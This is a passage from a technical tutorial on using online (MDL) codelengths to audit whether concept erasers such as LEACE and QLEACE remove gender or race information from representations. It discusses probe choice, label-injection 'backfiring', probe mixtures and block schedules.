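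The proof compares the code with the true label distribution, but the auditor knows only how many women and men are in the sample. The prior code uses those observed frequencies. Grünwald and Roos show that no code using one fixed pair of probabilities for the whole sample is shorter. A code based on the true probabilities is therefore at least as long, so a saving of k bits over the prior code is a saving of at least k bits over the true distribution. The bound holds whatever the true share of women is.

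The difference is usually small. If women and men are equally common in the population and a sample of 1,600 contains 820 women, the prior code takes 1,599.3 bits and a code based on the true distribution takes 1,600.

A probe usually has to learn the class frequencies from the labels, which further lengthens the online code. By the half-log rule, this adds about 5 bits for 1,600 labels, even if the probe ignores the vectors. A saving of 6 bits by chance should therefore be rarer than 1 in 64.

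All this assumes that the auditor drew the biographies at random and let the number of women vary. If the auditor instead picked exactly 800 women and 800 men, the labels are not independent, because someone keeping count could predict the last one with certainty and would have some information about the ones just before it. There are 1,600! / (800!)² possible orders, so a code that gives them equal probability takes 1,594.4 bits. Against that baseline, the saving shrinks from 6 bits to about a third of a bit, which is too little to count as evidence. The 24 bits from the last block would shrink to about 18, and a saving that large would still have at most a 1 in 300,000 chance of arising by luck.

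### What breaks the bound

**Repeated people or documents.** Suppose the 1,600 biographies describe only 800 people, each twice in nearly the same words. A probe can memorise a person's gender from the first biography and reuse it for the second. With the block schedule from the example, about 530 biographies have their duplicate in an earlier block, so the code could save about 530 bits even if the vectors revealed nothing about new people. Even 20 duplicated pairs could save 13 bits, and the bound would wrongly give a saving that large a probability of at most 1 in 8,192.

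The best way to stop a probe from looking up a person's label from their earlier texts is to keep one text per person. Putting all of a person's texts in the same block also prevents this, but a lucky guess about that person then counts several times. If every person had two texts with the same label, a saving of 6 bits would be only as surprising as a saving of 3 bits with one text per person.

Fitting the eraser on the coded labels makes the vectors depend on those labels, which violates the proof's first assumption. Fitting LEACE this way usually lengthens the code, but a learner that reversed its predictions could gain from the same dependence. In the earlier example, where reversed predictions were right 76% of the time, such a learner would save about 160 bits on the last block, even though the original vectors contained no gender information. A stopping rule that uses the coded labels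 also invalidates the bound, because the probe's predictions then depend on labels that Bob has not received.

If the auditor reports the shortest codelength from eight runs, identifying the chosen run takes 3 bits, which reduces the 6-bit saving to 3 bits. The probability of saving at least 3 bits by chance is at most 1 in 8. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes the extreme case, in which someone who has already seen the data designs a code that sends that exact sequence as a single "1".

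### What a missing saving leaves open

On average, the saving equals the information that the vectors contain about the labels, n · I(Y; R), minus the bits added by the probes' imprecise, overconfident or unsuitable predictions. A reliable saving therefore shows that the vectors contain such information. A saving of zero could mean that both amounts are zero or that both are, say, 500 bits. It shows only that any information in the vectors did not shorten the code for this learner with this many labels.

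By the same inequality, a large saving gives a lower bound on the leak, though there is no matching upper bound. Suppose a perfect probe predicts with the true probability of the labels given the vectors. If the labels are independent of one another once the vectors are known, the chance that a code fixed in advance beats this probe by 10 bits or more is at most 1 in 1,024. So if erased vectors save 600 bits, the auditor can be confident that a perfect probe would have saved at least 590 on the same labels.

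An audit can still find evidence of a leak when the code is longer than the prior code. Suppose the auditor shuffles the labels 63 times and the real labels give a shorter code than every shuffle. If the vectors and labels were unrelated, this would happen with probability at most 1/64, even if all 64 codes were longer than the prior code. The test also works with fixed class sizes, because shuffling preserves them. However, the size of the gap can't be converted into a probability in the same way. In the earlier control, the real labels took 64 bits fewer than the shuffled ones, but the probability of a fluke is not therefore 2⁻⁶⁴, because the code for shuffled labels does not correspond to the true label distribution.

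Auditors can also plant a leak to see whether their test would detect it. Shifting the women's erased vectors by 0.4 standard deviations along one direction adds about 0.03 bits of information per label, or 46 bits over 1,600 labels. If the codelength hardly changes, auditors cannot rule out a leak of that size just because the original codelength was no shorter than the prior code. This check covers only leaks of the same form, and a nonlinear pattern may be much harder to learn.

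Encrypted labels are the limiting case. Suppose an "eraser" deletes everything from a vector except a unique record number and one digit. The digit is the gender label, flipped or left alone depending on a secret bit. A pseudorandom generator uses a 128-bit key to produce the secret bit for each record number.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* why no practical probe could read this digit. By definition, no polynomial-time program without the key can distinguish the generator's output from random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such program can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist.

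Anyone with the key can recover every label. Alice could send all 1,600 labels by sending just the 128-bit key, so the vectors hold at least 1,472 bits of information about the labels. An auditor without the key would find no saving, just as after a perfect erasure. Ordinary erasers don't encrypt anything, but the example shows that no practical probe can prove that the mutual information is zero.

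### Excess description length

Two proposals from 2026 distinguish between what a learner absorbs from data and what remains unpredictable to it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* developed the first, excess description length (EDL), to study whether fine-tuning a language model draws out an ability it already has or teaches it a new one. EDL is the online codelength minus n · L_test, where L_test is the final model's held-out log loss. EDL is the part of Alice's message that has improved Bob's model of the world, and n · L_test is what he would still need to receive for n new labels.

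EDL is a practical version of surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues proposed earlier. Surplus description length subtracts the lowest loss any model of the chosen type could achieve. That loss is usually unknown, so EDL subtracts the trained model's loss instead. EDL is therefore never larger than surplus description length, and the two are equal when training finds the best model.

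*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proves that EDL is non-negative on average if training is "population-monotonic", meaning that no update is expected to make predictions on new data worse. This condition explains why random labels should give an EDL of zero. A model that starts by giving both genders a probability of 50% already has the lowest possible loss, 1 bit per label. If updates can't make it worse, it stays at 1 bit, so there is no excess to add up.

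Probes that overfit early violate the condition, as in the worked erasure example. The table uses the loss on the last block to estimate L_test for the real labels, and an assumed final loss of 1 bit per label for the probe trained on shuffled labels.

| Vectors and labels | Online codelength (bits) | L_test (bits per label) | EDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 460 | 0.15 | 220 |
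| Vectors from which gender is slower to learn | 725 | 0.15 | 485 |
| Erased vectors | 1,594 | 0.97 | 42 |
| Erased vectors, shuffled labels | 1,658 | 1.00 | 58 |

Shuffled labels give a higher EDL than the real ones, so the 42 bits are not evidence of a leak.

EDL can still help explain a codelength. The first two rows have the same final loss but very different EDLs, as they would if an eraser only disguised gender. An eraser that removed gender would push L_test up towards 1 bit. A low EDL alone is ambiguous, because it occurs both when the concept is gone and when a probe can read it almost immediately.

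*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* objects that EDL depends on a test set and so does not measure a model's complexity from its training alone. This dependence matters less in an erasure audit, because the auditor wants to know about new people.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose the second measure, epiplexity, to describe what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They find the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a given computing budget, and define epiplexity as the information in that model. Time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable to the observer.

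An observer without the key can find no pattern in the encrypted labels, so for that observer the labels have a time-bounded entropy of about 1 bit each and an epiplexity close to zero. Once the observer has the key, the entropy drops to almost zero. Shannon's mutual information doesn't depend on the observer's computing power, so it can't capture this difference.

Finzi and colleagues also argue that computation can create information for a limited observer, for example by exposing structure that the observer could not have found alone. This would explain how an eraser can make gender easier for a particular probe to predict without adding mutual information.

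For an erasure check, the time-bounded entropy would be more useful than epiplexity. If an auditor could show that it equals the entropy of the class frequencies, this would prove that no observer within the budget can use the vectors to predict the classes better than from their frequencies alone. A failed probe does not show this, because a better program may exist within the budget. The probe's codelength is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

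Finzi and colleagues' simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area under the loss curve above the final loss. If the auditor measures the final loss on new data, this calculation is the same as EDL and has the same problem with probes that overfit early. Their more rigorous estimate adds up the KL divergence between a teacher model and a student model during training.

Neither measure is an established tool for checking erasure. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity mainly for choosing training data, and they report that it tracks how well models generalise to data unlike their training set. Auditors could already borrow the idea of a stated budget by reporting the largest probe, number of labels and training time behind any claim that a concept is gone.

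## How the choice of probe changes the answer

A codelength depends on both the representation and the probe. In Voita and Titov's experiments, different probe settings gave different codelengths but led to the same conclusion, so there was no need to search for the right setting. The choice matters more for erased vectors, where two reasonable probes can lead to opposite conclusions about whether anything is left. In one study of edited images, one probe indicated that the eraser had removed information about the labels, and another indicated that it had added some.

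### Ten probe settings at layer 0

The evidence for stability comes from the control task with random part-of-speech tags. Voita and Titov repeated it with ten neural network probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. At ELMo's layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones with eight of the ten probes, but codelength was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

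Hewitt and Liang advised researchers to tune the probe to make the gap between its accuracy on real tags and on random tags as large as possible. Voita and Titov point out that such tuning does not help with questions whose answers nobody knows in advance, such as whether ELMo's layer 1 or layer 2 represents parts of speech better. With the tuned probe, the two layers' accuracies were still only 0.3 points apart.

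The codelengths themselves varied with the probe. Across the ten settings, the worst probe's online code for the random tags was 59% longer than the best probe's. The ranking stayed stable because the gap between the two sets of tags was also very large.

An erasure audit has no such margin because it compares the code with the prior code, and a weak remaining signal may save only a few bits in a thousand. In the worked example, a probe that needed 1% more bits would turn the 6-bit saving into a 10-bit loss.

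The ten probes were also all nonlinear networks that could learn both sets of tags, though they differed in width and depth. Erasure can leave a signal that only some kinds of probe can learn. LEACE, for example, removes what a linear probe could use and may leave everything else.

### A pattern that no linear probe can compress

Suppose an erased vector holds two numbers, each either +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The person it describes is a woman if the two numbers are equal and a man if they differ, a pattern known as exclusive or. Neither number alone gives any information about gender, but the two together determine it.

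The women's vectors are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and the men's are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so LEACE would leave the data unchanged. Belrose and colleagues proved that in this case no linear predictor can have a lower expected log loss than a constant. If half of 1,600 biographies are of women, a linear probe's code therefore takes at least 1,600 bits on average, and usually more because the probe overfits.

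A probe that counts women and men at each of the four points does far better. It smooths its counts as in the rare-concept example, and Alice and Bob update them after every label. Each point has about 400 people of a single gender, whose labels take

½ log₂(π × 400) ≈ 5.1 bits.

All 1,600 labels then take about 21 bits. The vectors and labels are the same in both cases, and only the probe has changed.

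Quirke and Belrose extended the theorem from linear predictors to polynomials. A quadratic predictor can multiply two of the vector's numbers together, and a cubic one can multiply three. Under a convex loss, a predictor of degree N cannot do better than a constant prediction if every class has the same moments up to order N, meaning the same average for each number and for each product of up to N numbers. For cross-entropy, these moments must also match if no predictor of degree N does better than a constant prediction.

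In the exclusive-or example, the product of the two numbers is always +1 for women and −1 for men, so a quadratic predictor succeeds. If gender instead depended on the sign of the product of three numbers, all first- and second-order moments would match between women and men, and a quadratic predictor would fail too. Whatever degree the auditor chooses, a predictor of that degree will miss some pattern that a predictor one degree higher would detect.

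More flexible probes can find more patterns, but they usually take more bits to learn. On vectors of 768 numbers, a linear probe has 769 weights, and a quadratic probe adds at least one more for each of the 294,528 pairs of numbers. If two of the numbers formed an exclusive-or pattern and the rest were noise, a linear probe would miss the pattern because it cannot represent it. An unregularised quadratic probe could represent it, but with only 1,600 labels to learn so many weights from, it would probably not find the right pair.

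### Erasing class information from images

Quirke and Belrose measured how much the choice of network matters in practice. They started from evidence that neural networks learn a dataset's simple statistics, such as means and covariances, before more complex patterns. They asked whether networks could still learn to classify images once those statistics no longer differed between classes.

They compared four ways of editing the images:

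- **LEACE** gives every class the same mean.
- **QLEACE** gives every class the same mean and the same covariance matrix. It uses a different transformation for each class.
- **ALF-QLEACE** (approximate label-free QLEACE) applies one transformation to all images. It removes the mean differences and the largest covariance differences but leaves the others.
- **The gradient-based method** adjusts the images directly until the classes' means and covariances almost match, with a penalty for moving far from the originals.

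The networks were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is not designed specifically for images; LeNet, a small convolutional network; ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network; and Swin V2, a transformer. The table gives codelengths for CIFAR10 after Quirke and Belrose normalised every pixel to zero mean and unit variance.

| Images | MLP | LeNet | ConvNeXt V2 | Swin V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.14 ± 0.05 | 5.62 ± 0.02 | 5.09 ± 0.09 | 8.18 ± 0.03 |
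| LEACE | 8.49 ± 0.10 | 6.59 ± 0.28 | 5.20 ± 0.15 | 9.00 ± 0.13 |
| ALF-QLEACE | 8.94 ± 0.14 | 6.83 ± 0.11 | 4.92 ± 0.05 | 8.67 ± 1.20 |
| Gradient-based | 10.02 ± 0.08 | 8.71 ± 0.09 | 5.37 ± 0.02 | 9.29 ± 0.06 |
| QLEACE | 11.41 ± 0.00 | 8.68 ± 0.24 | 1.67 ± 0.20 | 9.08 ± 0.13 |

The original table gives no unit. Its caption calls the figures increases, but they must be totals, because the table also gives figures for the unedited images. The unit is most likely 10,000 nats. The uniform code for CIFAR10's 50,000 training labels takes 50,000 × ln 10 ≈ 115,000 nats, or 11.5 in that unit, and the largest figure in the table is 11.41. If that is the unit, the MLP learned almost nothing from the images edited with QLEACE. Comparisons between the edited and unedited images do not depend on the unit.

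The figures are also only estimates of an online code's length. Quirke and Belrose trained each network on subsets of increasing size, measured its cross-entropy on a separate validation set, and took the area under the curve. On average, this gives the same result as using the loss on the next block if both sets of images come from the same distribution, and a large validation set makes the estimate less noisy. But Alice could not send the labels in a message of exactly that length, so the bound on lucky savings does not apply to the estimate.

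LEACE increased the codelength by 19% with an MLP probe and by 2% with a ConvNeXt probe, and that 2% increase is smaller than the spread in the ConvNeXt results. An auditor using the MLP would report that LEACE had made the classes clearly harder to learn, while one using the ConvNeXt could not tell whether it had made any difference.

The two networks' results differed even more with QLEACE, which lengthened the MLP's code by 60% and shortened ConvNeXt's by 67%. Measured with the MLP, QLEACE is close to a perfect eraser, but it made the images' classes much easier for ConvNeXt to predict.

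Changing the size of a network had much less effect than changing its type. Quirke and Belrose found that widening a network beyond about 500 to 1,000 units per layer did not shorten the code, either for the unedited images or after LEACE. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because they scaled the networks so that settings tuned on a narrow one still suited a wide one. If an auditor varies only the width of a probe and the codelength stays the same, that is therefore weak evidence that a different type of probe would give the same result.

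These were full image classifiers trained on edited pixels with ten classes, so a small probe on text vectors may not show effects of the same size. But ConvNeXt's code was short because of a flaw in the eraser that could occur with any kind of data.

### How an eraser can write the label back in

QLEACE has to know an image's class before it can edit the image. It shifts and rescales each class separately so that all classes end up with the same mean and covariance. For a single number, the transformation of class i is

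Tᵢ(x) = (σ̄/σᵢ)(x − mᵢ) + m̄,

where mᵢ and σᵢ are the class's mean and standard deviation, and m̄ and σ̄ are the averages of these over the classes. Quirke and Belrose derived the general version from the theory of optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Among the transformations that equalise means and covariances, it moves the data the least in mean squared distance.

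To see how this can go wrong, suppose each biography's vector is a single number, −1, 0 or +1, and there are as many women as men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share at 0 | 64% | 36% |
| Share at −1 and at +1 | 18% each | 32% each |
| Standard deviation before | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| QLEACE multiplies by | 7/6 | 7/8 |
| Possible values after | −1.167, 0, +1.167 | −0.875, 0, +0.875 |
| Standard deviation after | 0.7 | 0.7 |

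Before the edit, the number is only weakly related to gender. Someone at 0 is a woman with probability 0.64, and someone at −1 or +1 is a man with probability 0.64. A perfect probe would save 0.057 bits per label, or 92 bits over 1,600 labels.

After the edit, both genders have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.7, so no linear or quadratic predictor can beat a constant, and a quadratic probe's saving falls from 92 bits to zero. But only women have the values ±1.167, and only men have ±0.875. A probe that can tell these values apart can identify the gender of half the people with certainty, and its saving rises to 846 bits. The two probes would lead to opposite conclusions about the same eraser, as the MLP and ConvNeXt did.

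Pixel values have a limited range, so a set of images fits inside a box with one dimension for each colour channel of each pixel. Quirke and Belrose explain that QLEACE turns this box into a different slanted box for each class. A sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise these shapes. Quirke and Belrose call it "backfiring" when a network learns to exploit such patterns and reaches a lower loss than it did on the unedited data.

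Erasure can take a long time to backfire. In the main experiments on CIFAR10, Swin and ConvNeXt at first learned more slowly from the images edited with QLEACE than from any others. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss on the QLEACE images dropped sharply and ended below their loss on the unedited images.

For Swin, the slow start added more to the codelength than the late drop in loss removed. The codelength after QLEACE was longer than for the unedited images and close to that after LEACE, as in the table for normalised pixels. Judged by codelength alone, QLEACE would therefore seem moderately successful, even though the fully trained network predicted the classes better than before erasure. An auditor who also checked the loss on the last block would notice the problem.

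Using a simple network doesn't prevent backfiring either. Every MLP with two or three layers backfired on CIFARNet, another set of labelled images, although the MLPs did not backfire on CIFAR10. The same kind of probe may therefore find injected labels in one dataset but not in another.

ALF-QLEACE cannot inject labels because it applies the same transformation to every image, regardless of class, and a function of the vector alone never adds information about the label. An eraser used in practice has to work this way, since it will be applied to biographies with no recorded gender label.

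However, a single transformation usually cannot equalise the covariances without destroying a lot of other information. In the exclusive-or example, ALF-QLEACE could delete the diagonal direction along which the women lie. Every woman would then be at 0 and every man at √2 or −√2, so squaring the remaining coordinate would still reveal everyone's gender. Hiding gender completely would require deleting the other direction too, which would leave no information at all.

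A code can get shorter after erasure even when the eraser has not injected labels. ALF-QLEACE shortened ConvNeXt's code slightly, from 5.09 to 4.92. It cannot have added information, so the information that remained must have become easier for the network to learn. Quirke and Belrose attribute backfiring to all their quadratic methods in their conclusion, but rule it out for ALF-QLEACE in their introduction. The introduction is correct if backfiring means learning from injected labels.

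The gradient-based method lengthened the code for all four networks, and Quirke and Belrose saw no backfiring with it. But the method uses each image's class when editing it, so their results don't guarantee that it will never backfire. It also produces only edited images, with no transformation to apply to new ones.

### Probes in erasure papers from 2026

Recent papers on erasing concepts from text vectors judge their erasers by accuracy, which they measure with different probes. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) uses one type of network, while two other papers try several kinds of classifier.

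| Paper | Main probe | Runs | Other probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbari and colleagues | MLP with two hidden layers, and a support vector machine | Highest accuracy of ten | MLP with five hidden layers, random forests |
| Simai and colleagues | MLP with five hidden layers | Highest accuracy of three | Four-layer MLP, support vector machine, nearest neighbours |
| Avitan and colleagues | Two-layer MLP | One new probe per test | |

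A support vector machine looks for a boundary between two classes. Both papers that use one give it a radial kernel, so it classifies a vector by how close that vector is to selected training examples. It can therefore pick out small clusters of people of one gender that a neural network might take a long time to separate.

Akbari and colleagues erased a concept with a single encoder network, a simplified version of their method. MLP probes then performed no better than chance on the erased vectors, but a support vector machine reached about 80% accuracy. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the MLPs, the MLPs matched the support vector machine. They conclude that the MLPs had failed because they were hard to train on the original erased vectors, not because the information was gone. Codelengths from those MLPs would have been just as misleading, because a probe that performs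 at chance cannot shorten the code.

Two teams reached different conclusions about which probe is strongest. Simai and colleagues chose a five-layer MLP because it found more of the concept than any other probe in their search. Akbari and colleagues found more of the concept with their own combination of a smaller MLP and a support vector machine than with either a five-layer MLP or random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Both teams may be right, because they tested different erasers.

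Even for a single eraser, the best probe changes with the dataset. Simai and colleagues tried three more probes on vectors from Bias in Bios and two tweet datasets, DIAL-Mention and DIAL-Sentiment. In the tweets, the concept is race, with labels inferred from dialect.

| Probe | Gender, Bias in Bios | Race, DIAL-Mention | Race, DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
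| Four-layer MLP | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

The nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts the most common label among the most similar training examples, is the best of the three on the first two datasets and the worst on the third. Simai and colleagues conclude that their main results do not depend on the choice of an MLP. That conclusion is fair for the biographies and DIAL-Sentiment, where the probes are within about three points of the majority rate. On DIAL-Mention, however, the nearest-neighbour probe beats the majority rate by 7.2 points, while the MLP beats it by only 2.8.

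The difference is even larger in bits. If each probe were equally confident in all its guesses, and that confidence matched its accuracy, 52.9% accuracy would save 24 bits over 10,000 balanced labels and 57.3% would save 154. These figures don't subtract the bits needed to learn the probe.

Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without a probe, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero only if two variables are independent. They computed the HSIC between the erased vectors and the concept labels, then recomputed it 500 times with shuffled labels to see how large it would be by chance. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size and counted how often it rejected independence at the 5% level.

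| Sample size | DIAL-Mention | DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the eraser had worked perfectly, the test would reject independence about 1 time in 20. On DIAL-Sentiment, all three additional probes scored within about a point of the majority rate, yet the test still found a link between the vectors and race in half of the samples of 5,000. This result is more telling because the eraser was trained to minimise an estimate of HSIC. Like a probe, the test can miss a link in practice, because its power depends on the kernel and the number of examples.

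The *MANCE* paper uses the narrowest range of probes. Its method trains an MLP to predict the concept, then moves each vector to weaken that prediction, but only in directions in which natural vectors also vary. It trains a new MLP every eight rounds. Avitan and colleagues measured the remaining information with another MLP. They allowed accuracy on the information they wanted to keep to fall by at most three points. Under that limit, their strongest version reduced the probe's accuracy to an average of 0.0 points above the majority rate on text, and to within half a point of it in 32 of 37 settings.

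This is good evidence that the method prevents MLPs from recovering the concept, but the test uses the same kind of probe that the eraser trained against. A support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour probe might have recovered more. Avitan and colleagues also choose which round to report by its test accuracy, taking the one closest to the majority rate among those that stay within the permitted loss. With 2,400 test examples, the sampling error is about one point, so some of the near-perfect scores may be partly luck. They acknowledge that their results are measurements under a fixed probe protocol and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

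The safest policy for an auditor is to include at least one kind of probe that the eraser did not use in training. Running each probe on vectors with fewer dimensions also makes sense, since Akbari and colleagues found that this often raised accuracy. Bob can repeat the reduction if it uses only the vectors, as principal component analysis does.

Some of these classifiers need an extra step before they can produce a codelength. A support vector machine outputs a score, not a probability. Alice and Bob can convert the score to a probability by fitting a logistic curve to the scores of held-out examples whose labels Bob already has. A nearest-neighbour probe can use the share of neighbours with each label as the probability, smoothed like the counts in the rare-concept example.

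### Mixing several probes

An auditor who does not know which probe is best can combine them into one code. Suppose there are M probes, and probe m gives the whole sequence of labels y the probability Qₘ(y). The mixture gives it the average:

Q(y) = (Q₁(y) + Q₂(y) + … + Q_M(y)) / M.

The sum is at least as large as the best probe's term, so Q(y) is at least that probe's probability divided by M. Taking logarithms gives

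L_mixture ≤ L_best + log₂ M.

With eight probes, the mixture's code is at most 3 bits longer than the best probe's. This is never worse than computing all eight codes, picking the shortest and using 3 bits to tell Bob which one, and it can be slightly better. If two of the eight probes tie for the shortest code, the mixture adds at most 2 bits. Nobody has to choose a probe after seeing the results, so the bound on lucky savings applies directly to the mixture's codelength.

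Alice and Bob can compute the mixture as they go. They give every probe the same weight at the start and predict each label with the weighted average of the probes' probabilities. After each label, they multiply each probe's weight by the probability that probe gave to the true label, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. A probe that keeps making confident mistakes soon has almost no influence on the average.

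If the prior code is one of the mixture's M members, the mixture's code is never more than log₂ M bits longer than the prior code, however badly the probes overfit. This would prevent results such as a code for erased vectors that is twice as long as the uniform code.

A mixture of M probes adds at most log₂ M bits to the codelength, so it can contain a very large number of simple probes. In the earlier example, an exclusive-or pattern is hidden in two of 768 numbers, each +1 or −1. The auditor can set up one probe for each of the 294,528 pairs. Each probe keeps two sets of counts, one for people whose two numbers are equal and one for people whose numbers differ. The probe for the right pair needs about 11 bits to send 1,600 labels, and the mixture adds at most log₂ 294,528 ≈ 18 bits. The total is about 30 bits, compared with at least 1,600 for a linear probe.

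The mixture can also detect a weaker exclusive-or pattern, such as one where the rule is right for only 60% of people. A perfect probe would then save 46 bits over the 1,600 labels. Learning the two rates uses about 10 of those bits, and finding the right pair uses at most 18, which leaves a saving of about 18 bits. A linear probe would save nothing, and a full quadratic probe would probably lose far more than 46 bits to overfitting.

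This works so well only because the auditor guessed the form of the pattern. If gender depended on three numbers, every pair would be useless and the mixture would be slightly longer than the prior code. A realistic list for text vectors would include the prior code, a regularised linear probe, a small neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour probe, each with a few settings. With 32 members, the mixture is at most 5 bits longer than the best of them. Any conclusion that nothing remains would apply only to those 32 members.

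### Switching between probes

A mixture of complete codes does not help when a probe predicts badly at first and well later. In the worked example, the probe takes 18 more bits than the prior code on the second and third blocks and 24 fewer on the last. A half-and-half mixture of the two codes takes 1,595 bits, one more than the probe alone.

Alice and Bob can do better by using the prior code for the early blocks and switching to the probe afterwards. The costs of each block give these totals:

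| First block coded with the probe | Total (bits) |
|---|---|
| Block 2 | 1,594 |
| Block 3 | 1,584 |
| Block 4 | 1,576 |
| Block 5 | 1,576 |
| Never | 1,600 |

The two best options tie at 1,576 bits, 24 bits below the prior code. Telling Bob which of the five options Alice used takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so the net saving is about 22 bits. A mixture of all five saves one more bit because of the tie. Without switching, the saving was 6 bits. By the bound on lucky savings, the chance of a fluke falls from at most 1 in 64 to at most about 1 in 3 million, provided the auditor listed the options before looking at the losses.

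The same idea lets Alice and Bob switch from a simple probe to a more complex one. Marty and colleagues explain that, beyond the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels, the code needs on average enough bits to describe the model, plus a fixed number of extra bits for every label. A simple model takes fewer bits to describe than a complex one but needs more extra bits per label. The simple model therefore gives the shorter code when there are few labels, but the complex model does when there are many.

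Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear probe takes 100 bits to learn and then saves 0.01 bits per label, while a neural network takes 2,000 bits to learn and then saves 0.05 bits per label. The linear probe gives the shorter code up to 47,500 labels, after which the network does. An auditor who compared them on 20,000 labels and then used only the linear probe for a larger audit would miss most of the saving.

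Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits that also contained a misleading colour and a small watermark. The colour was easy to learn and the digit's shape was harder. Using more watermark patterns could make the watermark harder still to learn. As the training set grew, networks moved from simpler to more complex features, in the same order as the shortest codes.

Allowing more ways to switch between codes can increase the codelength. With eight probes, a single switch from the prior code to any probe at any of four points gives 33 options, including never switching, and adds at most about 5 bits. If Alice and Bob could instead choose any of nine codes for each of the last four blocks, there would be 6,561 options and the maximum would rise to 12.7 bits, more than half of the 24 bits available in the example.

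## How data order, block sizes and sample size change the answer

Even with a fixed probe family, the online codelength depends on the order of the labels, the number of labels, and where the auditor divides them into blocks. Order mostly adds noise, which averaging reduces, but the block boundaries and the number of labels can change the auditor's conclusion about an eraser.

### Four labels in two orders

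Some online codes have the same length whatever the order of the data. One of them ignores the representation and uses Laplace's rule, which assigns probability (m₁ + 1)/(m + 2) to the next label being a one after m labels, m₁ of them ones. Suppose Alice has two ones and two zeros to send. In the last column, she sends the first two labels with the uniform code and the other two with a Laplace estimate that she computes only once, after the second label.

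| Order | Laplace's rule, updated after every label | Laplace estimate frozen after two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/30, or 4.9 bits | 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 bits |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 2/5 = 1/30, or 4.9 bits | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits |

With updating, the denominators are always 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the numerators are 1 and 2 for the ones and the same for the zeros. *KG-MDL* (2023), which uses codes of this kind to find patterns in knowledge graphs, explains that changing the order only rearranges the factors of a product. So the total is log₂ 30 bits in any order.

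Freezing the estimate makes the codelength depend on the data order. After two ones, the frozen estimate gives a zero a probability of 1/4, and Alice has to use that probability for both zeros. Of the six possible orders, four take 4 bits and two take 6.

The same reasoning covers predictors that use the representations. A Bayesian probe averages over all possible weights θ, using a prior α:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ α(θ) Πᵢ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) dθ.

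The product inside the integral is the same in any order, so the examples are exchangeable under the model. By the chain rule, the probe's probabilities for successive labels multiply to the joint probability given by the integral, whatever the order.

An ordinary probe's codelength can depend on the order of the data, because Alice and Bob retrain the probe only at the cuts and because gradient descent finds one set of weights instead of averaging over all of them. Retraining after every label would remove only the first cause. But *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* points out that if the auditor shuffles the data at random, order adds variance to the codelength without changing its expected value.

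### A schedule that doubles

Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1% of the labels and double that share with each block until it reaches 3.2%. The remaining blocks end at 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100%. With 100,000 biographies, the first block holds 100 labels, the last holds 50,000, and Alice and Bob train ten probes. Doubling takes little compute because the ten training sets contain about 100,000 examples in total, about as many as a single probe would use if trained on all the data.

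The drawback is that one fitted probe codes half of the labels. If a different random initialisation changes that probe's loss by 0.002 bits per label, the total codelength changes by 100 bits, which is as much as the codelength of the first block. In the worked example with 1,600 biographies, an increase of 0.01 bits per label in the last block would turn the 6-bit saving into a 2-bit loss.

Percentages also make the first block very small when there are few labels. The relation-classification task in Voita and Titov's experiments has 6,851 training examples and 19 classes, so the first probe would train on about seven labels, too few to include most of the classes. *Rissanen Data Analysis* instead uses a first block of 64 labels, regardless of dataset size, and nine blocks in total, with a constant ratio between successive cuts. For 100,000 labels, that ratio is about 2.5, and the last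 block holds 60% of the labels.

### What finer cuts cost and gain

Closer cuts shorten the code because each probe codes fewer labels before a better one replaces it. The calculation behind the half-log rule gives a probe with k weights, trained on t labels, an excess loss of about k/(2t) nats per label. If the next cut comes at r × t labels, the probe codes (r − 1)t labels, with a total excess of (r − 1)k/2 nats. Updating after every label would reduce this to (k/2) ln r, so the excess with blocks is (r − 1)/ln r times as large.

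| Ratio between cuts | Learning cost, relative to updating after every label | Examples in all the training sets together | Share of labels in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.64 | 0.67n | 60% |
| 2 | 1.44 | n | 50% |
| 1.25 | 1.12 | 4n | 20% |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 10n | 9% |

Block sizes can decide the outcome of an audit. Suppose an eraser leaves 0.04 bits of information per label that a linear probe with 768 weights can use, and the auditor codes 200,000 labels. That information totals 8,000 bits. By the half-log rule, learning the weights takes about 6,760 bits if the probe is updated after every label, so the code is about 1,240 bits shorter than the prior code. With the same vectors, labels and probe family but a doubling schedule, learning takes about 9,760 bits, and the code is about 1,760 bits longer than the prior code. The half-log rule is only a rough guide for such probes,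 but the doubling schedule reliably gives a longer code as long as more data improves the probe.

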